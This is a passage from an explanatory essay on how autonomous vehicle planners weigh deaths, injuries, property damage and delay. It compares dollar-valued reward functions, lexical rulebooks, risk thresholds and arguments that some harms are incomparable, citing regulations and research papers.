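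The estimate is much less certain for any single state. State figures range from minus $1.12 million in Arkansas to $9.71 million in Wisconsin, and chance could explain the whole spread. Only three of the 21 states had a statistically significant relation between time and deaths. The average across all 21 was $1.14 million, but it would have been $2.31 million if journals had published only the three significant results. This uncertainty would make it hard for a car company to copy society's own rate.

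### The value of a statistical life

Government economists usually rely on the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is based on what people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of dying, rather than working backwards from past decisions. The US health department, HHS (2021), gives an example in which a typical person would pay $1,000 to cut the chance of dying in a given year by 1 in 10,000. If 10,000 people each paid that amount, they would spend $10 million and one fewer of them would be expected to die that year, so the VSL is $10 million. This is not a price on a particular person's life, because nobody knows whose death the money prevents.

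People make such trades without formal economic analysis. The Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) points to job choices and consumer purchases as private decisions in which safety is a significant factor.

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026) sets the current figure at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The department has raised the figure from $9.1 million in 2012, in line with prices and real incomes. It also publishes values for travel time, including special values for walking and waiting, so both the lives and the time in the speed-limit trade have an official price.

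Injuries count as fractions of a death. *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025) lists the fractions below, and the right-hand column shows each one multiplied by the $14.2 million figure.

| Injury | Fraction of VSL | Value at $14.2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.003 | $43,000 |
| Moderate | 0.047 | $667,000 |
| Serious | 0.105 | $1.49 million |
| Severe | 0.266 | $3.78 million |
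| Critical | 0.593 | $8.42 million |
| Fatal | 1 | $14.2 million |

At these rates, 333 minor injuries count as much as one death. The agency then adds economic costs such as medical bills, lost productivity, property damage and traffic delays. For large trucks, the total is $49,398 for a crash without injuries, $326,810 for a crash with injuries and $15,230,414 for a fatal one, in 2023 dollars. A crash with injuries therefore counts nearly seven times as much as one without, and a fatal crash counts about 308 times as much. In the current CARLA rules, hitting a pedestrian counts only 1.7 times as much as hitting a static object.

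The official figures have a stronger basis than the leaderboard's, but they also leave out fault and include legal and court costs only as an expense.

### A driving score in dollars

Knox and colleagues suggest applying the same method to a reward function. A trip's score would be the change in expected net profit for everyone it affects, with effects such as injuries and delays converted into money at the rate people would pay to avoid them. Engineers could then add up all the terms in dollars without choosing separate weights. Researchers had already trained systems to maximise money in stock trading and tax collection, but Knox and colleagues knew of no driving system that did so.

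In the narrow street example, suppose a scraped bollard costs $500 to repair and a death counts as $14.2 million. The path with a 1-in-2,000 chance of killing the cyclist then has an expected cost of $7,100, so the car scrapes the bollard. It would do so whenever the chance of a death was above 1 in 28,400. With the invented weights of 1 and 1,000, the car took the path that risked killing the cyclist.

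Putting a money value on risk also changes the case of a car that passes a cyclist slightly too close, adding a one-in-ten-million chance of a death. That chance is now valued at $1.42. If the only passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, the car should wait behind the cyclist for up to about four minutes rather than pass. If three other cars with one person in each are stuck behind it, the limit falls to about one minute. A fixed rule such as "never pass closer than 1.5 metres" would be safer in the first case but would not take the queue into account, though whether the queue should make any difference to the cyclist's safety is a separate question.

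Asking what something is worth to people can also correct a badly designed term in the score. Knox and colleagues compare a ride service that always drops passengers halfway to their destination with one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. A score based on distance covered would rate both services the same on average. Most commuters would much prefer the second, and a score based on what they would pay should reflect that.

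Knox and colleagues also address the fear that small savings will crowd out safety. They argue that including the cost of fuel in a reward function, at its correct weight, should have a negligible effect on how often the car crashes, because avoiding a crash is worth so much more. On this view, the reward functions in their survey performed badly because of their weights, not because they used a single scale.

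### Can every goal be one number?

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is much broader than anything Knox and colleagues need to claim. Under this hypothesis, everything we mean by goals and purposes can be expressed as maximising the expected total of a single number received at each step. If he is right, a designer may struggle to find the right numbers for damage, aggression and death, but will never need more than one scale.

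Bowling and colleagues set out to discover what goals have to be like for the hypothesis to be true. One of their examples is an autonomous taxi that must balance safety, punctuality and energy use between an airport and a university. They assume that a goal can be described as a ranking of histories, including gambles between them. The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms then give each history a number, but that is not enough for an ordinary reward function, which awards points for what has just happened without remembering what came before. For this they need a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. The symbol γ (gamma) is a discount between 0 and 1 that sets how much later events count. When γ is 1 and later events count in full, the axiom is:

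½(t·A) + ½B ~ ½(t·B) + ½A

Here t·A means that event t happens and trip A follows. Let t be a scraped bollard, A a quiet trip and B a trip that ends in a fatal crash. A coin toss decides which trip the car makes. Under the axiom, it must not matter whether the scrape comes before the quiet trip or the fatal one, because the scrape adds the same penalty to either. That seems right for a bollard.

The axiom seems less right if t is ten seconds of reckless tailgating. Many people would think it worse for the tailgating to come before the death than for it to come before a quiet trip while the death follows careful driving. A sum with one fixed weight for tailgating and another for death cannot express this preference, which violates the axiom. Bowling and colleagues show that a similar failure disappears if the reward function receives more information. The car could therefore keep a record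 of how it had been driving, and a death after reckless driving could carry a larger penalty. But the designers would first have to decide that recklessness makes a death worse, and by how much.

Limits on risk also cause trouble for the hypothesis. Bowling and colleagues show that a goal of the form "get the best result, provided the risk stays below a cap" can violate independence. Suppose the cap is a one-in-a-million chance of a death. A careful trip takes 30 minutes with half that risk, and a brisk trip takes 20 minutes with one and a half times that risk, so only the careful trip is allowed. Now suppose a coin is tossed before setting off. Heads means a slow, hour-long trip with no risk, and tails means the careful or brisk trip, whichever was planned. Averaged over the toss, both plans are under the cap and the plan with the brisk trip is faster, so the preference reverses. Defenders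 of a single scale can fairly reply that the cap is at fault, because on tails the brisk trip is as dangerous to the people in the car's way as it would be without the toss.

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue against scoring a system with a single number, or scalar, and propose a separate score for each objective. They are responding to the claim that maximising one reward is enough to produce every kind of intelligence, but part of their argument applies to any weighted sum. Some reasonable compromises can never get the highest total, whatever weights the designers choose.

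Suppose a car has three possible driving styles, each with penalty points for delay and danger. The fast style has 0 for delay and 10 for danger, the slow style has 10 and 0, and the moderate style has 6 and 6. With equal weights of one half, the fast and slow styles each score 5 and the moderate style scores 6. Any other split of the weights lowers the total for either the fast or the slow style and leaves the moderate one at 6, so the moderate style never has the lowest total.

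This is a good objection to weighted sums, but a single number can be calculated in other ways. If the designers square each penalty before adding, the fast and slow styles score 100 each and the moderate style scores 72, which is the lowest. The theorem permits this when the points stand for actual outcomes, such as minutes lost. But if the danger points stand for the probability of a death, that probability has to count in direct proportion. A defender would then point out that a fleet driving fast on half its trips and slowly on the other half averages 5 on each measure, which beats the moderate style on both.

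Vamplew and colleagues also argue that separate scores make it easier for a system to adapt when priorities change, because it can learn about several goals at once and switch between them. Some goals, such as a strict ranking of harms, violate continuity and so cannot be expressed as a single number. Knox and colleagues see a use for separate scores when, for instance, fuel prices keep changing. But they note that someone often still has to decide how to combine the scores before the car can drive, so separate scores only postpone the choice of an exchange rate.

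### Where the argument falls short

The theorem does not determine which weights to choose, because its axioms only rule out inconsistent preferences. The weight of 1,000 came from a judgement that a scrape is as bad as a 1-in-1,000 chance of a death. Someone who put the chance at one in a billion would get a weight of a billion and satisfy the axioms equally well. Someone who thought a scratched bumper was worse than a stranger's death could also satisfy them.

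The theorem shows that preferences that obey the axioms can be represented by numbers, but it does not prove that preferences ought to obey them. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, warn that designers who write down a reward function are forcing their goal to fit the axioms, and should ask whether that is appropriate. They are especially concerned about completeness, which requires a ranking even of things like happiness and justice. In their view, a reward function can express only goals that involve neither incomparability nor incommensurability. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) also treats the theorem's assumptions as open to further study.

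Abel and colleagues are right about incomparability, because completeness excludes it by definition. Their point about incommensurability needs qualifying. The theorem builds a scale from a person's preferences between gambles, and that person can have such preferences about deaths and bollards while denying that the two share any natural unit. Defenders can therefore use the scale without claiming anything about what the harms have in common. But they can't present 1,000 as a fact about death, because a company worried only about lawsuits could arrive at the same number as one that cared about cyclists.

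Defenders give two arguments that the axioms bind us. One is the money-pump argument, in which people with inconsistent preferences agree to a series of trades that leaves them worse off. The other is that a car must do something when it reaches the van in the narrow street, so it will act as though one path were at least as good as the other. This second argument proves little, because Bowling and colleagues themselves distinguish between being indifferent and having no preference at all, and a planner that picks a path would look the same from outside in both cases.

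Psychologists have shown that people often violate the axioms in practice. Bowling and colleagues answer that people's goals are distinct from how they pursue them, so irrational behaviour does not refute a theory of goals. This is fair, but it weakens the implied-price argument, which relies on inferring people's values from their behaviour. If behaviour is a poor guide to goals, the 65 mph limit may reveal little about how much Americans valued their lives.

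Even a perfectly measured price would describe the states' choice without justifying it. Vox compared the speed-limit result with the $7.4 million that the US Environmental Protection Agency placed on a statistical life, and concluded that the higher limits had been a big net loss for society. The trade also looks poor in hours alone, because a person killed with 40 years left to live loses about 350,000 hours, nearly three times what other drivers gained. Lawmakers may have chosen badly, and a car that used their rate to trade time against lives would repeat the mistake.

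The rate may not transfer to city streets. On a rural interstate, most of the people who face the extra danger are in vehicles and also save time. When a self-driving car drives faster through a town, its passengers save time, but pedestrians face much of the danger. The rate that drivers accepted for themselves is weak evidence of the rate they may impose on pedestrians.

The defenders' best answer is that these criticisms themselves depend on a common scale. Vox could call the higher limits a mistake only because both figures were in dollars per life. Inconsistent exchange rates also lead to avoidable deaths. Imagine a fleet that gives up 50,000 hours of travel time for each life it saves at junctions, but 200,000 hours for each life it saves on motorways. Driving slightly faster on motorways would gain 200,000 hours for each extra death, and using those hours for greater caution at junctions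 would save four people. If the designers refused on principle to compare the two settings, three more people would die for the same total travel time. This is a very strong argument for checking the exchange rates in a car's software.

The total should not necessarily settle every decision. A memo published by the U.S. Coast Guard reminds government economists that costs and benefits, including those based on the value of a statistical life, are not meant to be the only test of a regulation. The law may require or forbid some measures regardless of their costs and benefits. Economists who advise on a regulation can leave the final judgement to someone else, but a planner that minimises a total acts on the result several times a second.

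Prices based on willingness to pay have further limits. The VSL is derived from small risks, and a person who pays $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death would not accept certain death for $10 million. The figure therefore suits the tiny risks of an ordinary commute better than an emergency in which someone is likely to die. It also depends on what people can afford, so the official value rises with real incomes even though deaths are no worse than they were in 2012. Using one average for everybody prevents a rich passenger from counting for more than a poor pedestrian. Defenders of a single scale can reasonably welcome this, but the reason for using an average is fairness, which cannot be derived from what each person would pay.

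Aggressive driving is the hardest of the three wrongs to price. A passenger late for a flight might pay $50 for a car that tailgates slower traffic out of the way, while the driver in front might pay only $5 to be left alone. Even after subtracting the cost of the extra crash risk, a score based on net profit could favour intimidating the other driver. The theorem would allow the designers to add a penalty for intimidation as such. But they could not base the size of that penalty on what people would pay, because they would be adding it to overrule the result those amounts produced.

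## The case for ranking harms instead of weighing them

People who dislike putting a price on a death or an act of intimidation often propose ranking harms instead. A ranking needs no exchange rates between harms, only an order of priority. If protecting life ranks above protecting property, the car compares two paths on the risk to life and considers property only when that risk is equal. Under this rule, called lexical priority, any difference on a higher concern overrides all differences on lower ones. The name comes from the dictionary, where "azure" precedes "bat" because "a" comes before "b", whatever letters follow.

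### Two paths and a bollard

Suppose Path 1 is certain to hit a bollard and carries a 1-in-a-million risk of killing someone. Path 2 spares the bollard, but its risk of a death is 2 in a million. With weights of 1 for a bollard and 1,000 for a death, the penalties are:

- Path 1: 1 + (1,000 × 1/1,000,000) = 1.001
- Path 2: 0 + (1,000 × 2/1,000,000) = 0.002

A planner that adds up penalties takes Path 2. One that strictly ranks harms, with life first, takes Path 1 because the risk of a death is lower, whatever happens to the bollard. The weighted sum agrees with the ranking only if a death weighs more than a million bollards, since Path 2's extra one-in-a-million risk of death has to outweigh one bollard. At $500 for a bollard and the official $14.2 million for a death, a death weighs only as much as 28,400 bollards, so the car takes Path 2.

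Supporters of the ranking think that no number of scraped bollards adds up to a death, because the damage is spread across many owners, each of whom can repair it or claim on insurance. A weighted sum treats a million scrapes as one enormous loss, though nobody suffers such a loss. The person who dies loses everything and cannot be compensated. If the planner's path has to be justifiable to each person it affects, no bollard owner has a complaint nearly as strong as that of the person who would be killed.

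This argument is strongest when a death is certain, but Path 2 will almost certainly kill nobody, and people accept extra risks of one in a million all the time. Supporters have to reply that these risks add up across a fleet, which would kill one more person on average for every million times it took Path 2. The reply is reasonable, but it requires judging the car's general policy instead of the single manoeuvre.

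A hard constraint is related to a ranking, but it only excludes the paths that break it and does not compare the rest. A limit of 1.5 in a million on the risk of a death would exclude Path 2 and leave Path 1. But if a van pulls out and every available path exceeds the limit, the constraint excludes them all, whereas a ranking still identifies the least dangerous path.

### Life before property in German rules

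Germany has adopted a ranking of this kind. In 2017 the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, appointed by the federal transport minister, published twenty rules. Rule 7 covers dangerous situations that remain unavoidable despite every technical precaution. It gives top priority to protecting human life and requires designers to program the car, as far as the technology allows, to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people.

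In conflicts between people, Rule 9 prohibits any distinction based on personal features such as age, sex or physical condition, as well as offsetting victims against one another. The commission added that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, and that people who create mobility risks must not sacrifice uninvolved people.

The German parliament turned part of this into law in 2021. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act requires a car with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the car cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, the system must consider the importance of each, giving human life the highest priority. If every option endangers human lives, the system must not weigh those lives further by personal characteristics.

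The statute is narrower than the commission's rules. It does not repeat the ban on offsetting victims, and it gives top priority to life, whereas Rule 7 puts all personal injury above property. The statute is therefore less clear than Rule 7 about whether a car should demolish a shop front to avoid bruising someone's shin.

Both texts are about situations where some harm is unavoidable, so neither settles what a car should do about an extra risk of one in a million on an ordinary street. The commission did not think that every risk to life outranks everything else, since its Rule 2 allows the licensing of automated cars that promise to cause less harm than human drivers, a much lower standard than causing none.

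### How a rulebook works

Engineers at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company owned by the parts supplier Aptiv, developed a general way to write down rankings. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) defines a rulebook as a set of rules with a priority order.

Each rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a number. Zero means the outcome complies with the rule, and higher numbers mean worse violations. A rule can express a traffic law or a preference for comfort or a short route. An outcome includes the movements of everyone on the road, not just the car's own path.

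The designer has to decide what each rule measures. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, the simplest rule gives 0 if the car stays below the limit and 1 if it does not. Censi and colleagues consider this of little use, because a car that had to break the limit would have no reason to break it only slightly. They suggest measuring the time spent above the limit, or multiplying that time by the greatest excess speed. These two measures can rank the same pair of cars differently. A car that spends 4 seconds above the limit and peaks at 55 km/h does better on time than one that spends 10 seconds above it and peaks at 47 km/h, but worse on the combined measure, where it scores 4 × 10 = 40 against 10 × 2 = 20.

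One proposed rule for collisions with people measures the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies. A car that cannot avoid hitting someone should then still brake as hard as it can, because braking reduces that energy. If the rule adds up the energy across everyone hit, two people who each absorb 1,000 joules count the same as one person who absorbs 2,000. A rulebook can therefore still contain exchange rates within a rule, even though it removes them between rules.

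The priority order is what mathematicians call a pre-order. If rule A is at least as important as rule B, and B is at least as important as C, then A is at least as important as C. One rule can rank above another, two rules can rank equally, or the order can leave them unranked. The rulebook then orders outcomes as follows:

*Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less than y does.*

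An option that is worse than another in some respect can rank above it only if it is better in a more important respect. When all the rules are in a single list ordered by importance, this is the same as lexical priority.

The definition can also leave two outcomes unranked. In an example from Censi and colleagues, an obstacle stands in the car's lane and the car has four possible paths. The table shows 1 for a violation and 0 for compliance.

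| Path | Gets blocked | Leaves the lane | Passes too close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Squeeze past | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Swing wide | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Swing wider | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The rule against getting blocked has the highest priority and the rule favouring short paths has the lowest. Lane keeping and clearance sit between them, with neither ranked above the other. Staying behind the obstacle is therefore the worst path, and swinging wide is better than swinging wider because it is shorter. The rules do not rank squeezing past against swinging wide. Both get past the obstacle, but squeezing past is worse on clearance and swinging wide is worse on lane keeping. The difference in length cannot decide between them because the rule favouring short paths ranks below both lane keeping and clearance.

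Two rules in a rulebook may be unranked only because their order has been left open, which is a weaker claim than that they are incomparable. Censi and colleagues regard such gaps as freedom for manufacturers to settle details that the specification does not need to fix. A manufacturer can rank two unranked rules, merge rules of equal rank, or add a new rule at the bottom, and they prove that none of these steps reverses a preference already in the rulebook. For example, the car squeezes past an obstacle if the manufacturer ranks lane keeping above clearance, and swings wide if clearance ranks higher.

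Merging two equally ranked rules can bring weights back, because one permitted method is to add them with positive weights. In one test, Censi and colleagues combined a rule against changing lanes near an intersection with a rule against sharp turns, and the weight they gave to turning affected which path the car took.

### From nuTonomy's cars to newer rulebooks

Censi and colleagues report that nuTonomy used rulebooks on its self-driving cars, with about 15 rules in its production code. They estimated that complete coverage for Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in roughly a dozen priority groups, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals. They caution that their examples are simplified and may not represent the company's products. The paper is good evidence that engineers can build a car around a ranking, but it does not show how any car on the road ranked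 particular harms.

The only priority they treated as settled was that human safety comes first. They thought national or global regulations should set the other safety and liability priorities after public debate, because engineers should not make those choices alone.

In one of their tests, they led the planner to believe that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, too close for the car to stop. One was driving the wrong way in the car's own lane and the other was in the opposite lane. With a single rule for all collisions, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, because that path left more room to brake and made the impact slower. When they ranked collisions that would be the car's fault as worse than collisions caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed. A rulebook can rank liability above the severity of the crash,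 as this one did, and someone who believes in putting life first should reject that order.

Later researchers changed how the order is built. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) sorts rules into ranked classes, so every pair of rules can be compared. If the most important violations on two paths fall in the same class, the path with the smaller maximum violation in that class is better. *ScenicRules* (2026) lets the order of rule groups change with the driving context and describes an algorithm that swaps groups to fit people's stated preferences between paths.

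*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) lists 25 rules with exact conditions, such as a limit of 3 metres per second squared on sideways acceleration, but its rules on turn signals and lane selection are placeholders that no path can violate. A regulator who relied on the rules' names would overestimate how many rules the planner enforces.

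### When a tiny risk decides everything

Critics of strict ranking object that the top concern determines every decision, because two real paths almost never carry exactly the same risk of a death. If one path's risk is 1.000 in a million and the other's is 1.001, the car must take the safer path, however much property damage, discomfort or delay that causes. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz et al., 2026) gives a similar example, in which a path with costs of 3.005 on the top concern and 100 on the next is preferred to one with costs of 3.006 and 2. No planner can predict risks that precisely, so errors in its estimates would often determine whether the car destroyed a fence.

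A strict ranking would also weaken traffic law. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) describes a highway with a 65 mph limit where most people drive at 80. Driving at either speed may increase the risk of an accident. If safety strictly outranks the law, the car should speed whenever it estimates that 80 is even slightly safer.

Taken literally, a life-first ranking would keep the car parked, since every trip adds some risk of killing someone. The reward functions that failed Knox and colleagues' parked-car test accepted far too many crashes, whereas a strict ranking fails it because it accepts no crash rate above zero. A supporter can reply that some trips save lives, or that a passenger without a self-driving car might drive herself and be more dangerous. These replies help justify trips by ambulances and tired commuters,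 but not a trip that someone would otherwise skip.

Money lost to property damage could also have saved lives. A fleet that always takes Path 1 destroys a million bollards for each death it prevents, at a cost of $500 million. If its owner could buy safety measures that save one life for every $14.2 million, the same money would save 35 people. Someone who cares only about saving lives therefore has a reason to avoid destroying bollards. Supporters of the ranking may answer that nobody will spend the money that way. They may also answer that a car's maker owes safety to the people near the car and cannot make up for endangering them by saving others elsewhere. The second answer is better, but it supports a duty to particular people rather than a general priority for saving lives.

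Harms are even harder to rank when they are closer in seriousness. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) ranks avoiding a collision above keeping a three-second gap, which few people would dispute. But suppose designers must rank aggressive driving against property damage. If avoiding aggressive driving comes first, the car must hit any number of bollards rather than follow another driver slightly too closely for a second. If avoiding property damage comes first, the car may tailgate for ten miles to avoid one scrape. Most people would want to know how much tailgating and how much damage each choice involves, but a strict ranking ignores those amounts. The case for lexical priority is therefore much stronger when comparing death with property damage than when comparing aggressive driving with property damage.

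### Risk thresholds

One repair is to decide how much risk is acceptable and rank paths only by the amount above it. In the risk-aware rulebooks that Wongpiromsarn proposes, each rule has its own measure of risk and its own threshold:

excess risk = risk − threshold, or zero if the risk is at or below the threshold

All paths with zero excess rank equally under the rule, and lower-priority rules decide between them. If every path is above the threshold, the one with the smallest excess ranks first. The bollard example then depends on where the threshold lies. Risks here are measured in deaths per million.

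| Threshold | Excess on Path 1 | Excess on Path 2 | The car takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Path 1 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Path 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | Path 2 |

This lets the car leave the garage if the risk of driving stays below the threshold. It also stops meaningless differences between very small risks from deciding the route.

The measure of risk need not be an average. Suppose one path has a 10 percent chance of a bump at 2 metres per second, and another has a 1 percent chance of a crash at 15 metres per second. Wongpiromsarn lets designers compare such paths by average, by worst case, or by two measures from finance. Value at risk at the 99 percent level is the lowest impact speed that has at least a 99 percent chance of not being exceeded. Conditional value at risk is the average over the worst 1 percent of cases.

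| Measure of impact speed (m/s) | Path with the likely bump | Path with the rare crash |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Value at risk, 99 percent | 2 | 0 |
| Conditional value at risk, 99 percent | 2 | 15 |
| Worst case | 2 | 15 |

The path with the rare crash is safer by the first two measures, and value at risk does not count the crash at all. The same path is far more dangerous by the other two measures, so the choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of threshold.

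Wongpiromsarn later developed an algorithm that searches for the best driving policy under such a rulebook. It works down the list of rules and, at each level, keeps the policies that meet the threshold, or those with the lowest risk if none do. It can stop whenever time runs out and report how far its answer might be from the best one at each level.

Thresholds have a serious drawback, because the car ignores any risk below them. With a threshold of 5 in a million, the car would choose a path with a risk of 4.9 in a million over a path with no risk at all if the first gave a slightly smoother ride. Wongpiromsarn presents this indifference as an advantage, since it lets lower-ranked rules influence the choice. But a driver who puts someone else in avoidable danger for a smoother ride does something wrong, even if the danger is small. Designers could list the risk to life again lower in the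 ranking and weigh it against comfort there. They would then need an exchange rate again, though only for small risks.

A threshold also makes the car treat similar risks very differently. If the threshold is 5, a path with a risk of 5.1 is barely more dangerous than one with a risk of 4.9, yet the car would accept any amount of property damage to avoid the first path.

### Tolerances and cycles

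Another repair treats two risks as equal when they are close together, wherever they fall on the scale. This looks more natural than a fixed line, but it can make preferences go round in circles. Suppose the tolerance is 1.5 deaths per million, and the car has three paths:

| Path | Risk of a death, per million | Bollards hit |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0 | 3 |
| Middle | 1 | 2 |
| Bold | 2 | 1 |

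The cautious and middle paths differ in risk by 1, which is within the tolerance, so the planner compares the damage and ranks the middle path higher. The middle and bold paths also differ by 1, so it ranks the bold path higher. But the cautious and bold paths differ by 2, which is outside the tolerance, so it ranks the cautious path higher. Every path ranks below another, so there is no best choice.

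Two paths can each be close in risk to a third without being close to each other. If a difference of 1 counts as close, then 0 is close to 1 and 1 is close to 2, but 0 is not close to 2. Thresholds avoid this problem because a path's excess over the threshold does not depend on which other path the planner compares it with. Wongpiromsarn proves that the resulting order contains no cycles.

An engineer could avoid the deadlock by finding the lowest available risk, discarding every path more than 1.5 above it, and choosing the least damaging path from the rest. Of the three paths above, this rule discards the bold one and selects the middle one. But if a parked lorry blocks the cautious path, the lowest available risk rises to 1, so the bold path is allowed again and the car takes it, although neither the middle nor the bold path has changed.

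A planner that compares each new path only with its current one has a worse problem. It could accept a small rise in risk to save a bollard, then another small rise to save another bollard, until the total risk was far above anything it would have accepted at the start.

Halder and colleagues instead sort violations into grades with fixed boundaries, because they regard speeding by 0.5 or 1 km/h as practically equivalent and speeding by 10 km/h as much worse. Each path gets one grade per rule, which prevents cycles in the ranking. But a small difference still counts if it crosses a boundary, while a larger one within a grade does not, and sorting can reverse the original ranking. For example, if two paths get the same grade for progress, the one with slightly less progress can rank higher because it stays closer to its lane.

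### Why a strict ranking has no single score

A strict (lexical) ranking violates the continuity axiom behind the usual method of turning preferences into numbers. No other formula can represent such a ranking of two quantities either, if both can take any value on a continuous scale. *Lexicographic Descent* (Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues, 2024) cites this result, which the economist Gérard Debreu established in 1954.

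The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a formula gave each combination of risk and damage a single score, with lower scores for better outcomes.

1. At any given level of risk, an outcome with no damage is better than an outcome with one broken bollard. Their scores must therefore differ, which leaves a gap between them.
2. Every outcome at a higher level of risk is worse than both, so its score must lie above that gap. The gaps for different levels of risk therefore never overlap.
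3. Every gap contains at least one fraction, meaning a ratio of whole numbers. Each level of risk can therefore have a fraction of its own.
4. Mathematicians can put all fractions in a numbered list, but they have proved that no such list can hold every point on a continuous scale. There are more levels of risk than fractions, so the formula cannot exist.

For any two paths, a large enough weight on death still gives the same answer as the ranking. In the bollard example, the weight must be more than a million, but if the extra risk were only one in a billion, it would have to be more than a billion. Penlington and colleagues explain that, in general, no finite weight works for every pair, so they shrink the lower-priority weights relative to the higher ones as the search for a path goes on. Starting with extreme weights would make the search numerically unstable, and it could get stuck on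 a poor path because the top rule would outweigh guidance from the others.

The difficulty disappears when the number of possible outcomes is finite, which is another reason Halder and colleagues sort violations into grades. In their example, a car meets a broken-down vehicle. Collision has two grades (0 and 1), lack of progress seven (0 to 6), and leaving the lane four (0 to 3). The planner multiplies these grades by 32, 4 and 1 respectively and adds the results.

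| Path | Collision | Lack of progress | Leaving the lane | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to its lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Passes without returning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Gets furthest but strays most | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stays in lane with little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

Without a collision, the worst score is (6 × 4) + 3 = 27. A collision adds 32, so no combination of lower-priority violations can outweigh it. The planner uses an ordinary weighted sum and still follows the ranking of grades exactly. In this example, however, all collisions share one grade, so a scraped bumper counts the same as a death. To distinguish them, designers would have to add grades or rules.

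Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, similarly found that a weighted sum and a lexical method with a threshold led software to the same best strategy in a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man. The software had to learn not to eat ghosts, although eating them earned points.

A defender of a single scale could argue that every ranking in a real car is a weighted sum with a very large weight on death, because computers store numbers with limited precision. Suppose the software records risk in steps of one in a billion and can foresee damage to as many as 100 bollards. To reproduce the ranking, a death must weigh more than 100 billion bollards, or $50 trillion at $500 each. With steps ten times finer, the figure would be $500 trillion. The weight depends on how the software rounds its numbers, so it is not a serious estimate of how bad a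 death is. The original objection also still applies, because a planner with such a weight would let tiny risks of death decide everything, as the ranking does.

### Is a threshold an exchange rate in disguise?

Most practical rankings need a threshold or something like it, and someone has to choose the number. Critics can argue that this person is trading lives against property after all. In the bollard example, raising the threshold from 1.5 to 5 in a million switches the car from Path 1 to Path 2. Over a million such choices, a regulator who knowingly picks 5 accepts one more death on average to spare a million bollards.

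The same applies to rules that seem unrelated to prices. Salem, Nolte and colleagues (2024) argue in *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* that specifying how a car should behave always involves assumptions and trade-offs. At a pedestrian crossing, passengers may want the car to stop only if a collision is imminent, while pedestrians may expect it to slow down early. Any definition of "too close" favours one group and somewhat disadvantages the other.

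Supporters of thresholds can reply that a threshold does not apply a fixed exchange rate between harms. With a threshold of 1.5 in a million, the car will raise the risk of death from 0 to 1 in a million to save a bollard, because both risks are acceptable. It will not raise the risk from 1 to 2 in a million to save a bollard, because 2 in a million is over the threshold. The extra risk and the saving are the same in both cases. A weighted sum would make the first choice only if a death weighed less than a million bollards, and the second only if it weighed more, so no fixed weight can produce both.

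A regulator can also choose a risk threshold without considering what benefits the extra risk would bring. It might use the risk that a careful human driver imposes on other people, on the ground that nobody may impose more. The threshold would fall if human drivers became safer, but unlike an exchange rate based on repair costs, it would stay the same if bollards became more expensive.

The supporters are right about how the car decides, and the critics are right that every threshold implies a price. A regulator should calculate that price before setting the threshold, and should be able to explain a rule that spends $500 million on bollards for each life saved. But the regulator need not base the rule on that price, and a threshold protects people in a way that a fixed exchange rate between money and lives cannot. At the official money values, a planner that minimises total cost would accept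 an even chance of killing a pedestrian to avoid $8 million of property damage. With a life-first threshold of a few in a million, the car would accept the damage, even if it were ten times as expensive, as long as it had a path with a risk to life below the threshold.

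## The case that some conflicts have no correct weights

Neither fixed weights nor a strict ranking works well for harms that are close in seriousness, such as crowding a cyclist for several seconds and braking hard enough to bruise a passenger. On a third view, such a conflict has no correct weights for designers to find. Supporters do not claim this about every conflict. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes a choice between arriving slightly earlier with a 50% chance of killing a pedestrian and arriving later with everyone safe. Arriving later is clearly better, even without precise weights.

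### The small-improvement test

Suppose a designer has studied both manoeuvres and thinks that neither is better. They might be equally good, as two £5 notes are equally valuable. To test this, she improves one slightly by shortening the crowding from four seconds to three and a half. If the manoeuvres were equally good, the improved one would now be better, just as a £5 note and a penny are worth more than a £5 note alone. But she may still not think that crowding the cyclist for three and a half seconds is better than bruising the passenger.

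In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman (2021) sets out this argument, which he takes from Ruth Chang. Let A be the four-second crowding, A+ the shorter crowding, and B the hard braking.

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, A+ would be better than B.
5. Therefore A is not better than B, not worse, and not equally good.

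Chang's example is a choice between apple pie and lemon sorbet on taste alone. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but someone torn between the two desserts may be just as torn afterwards.

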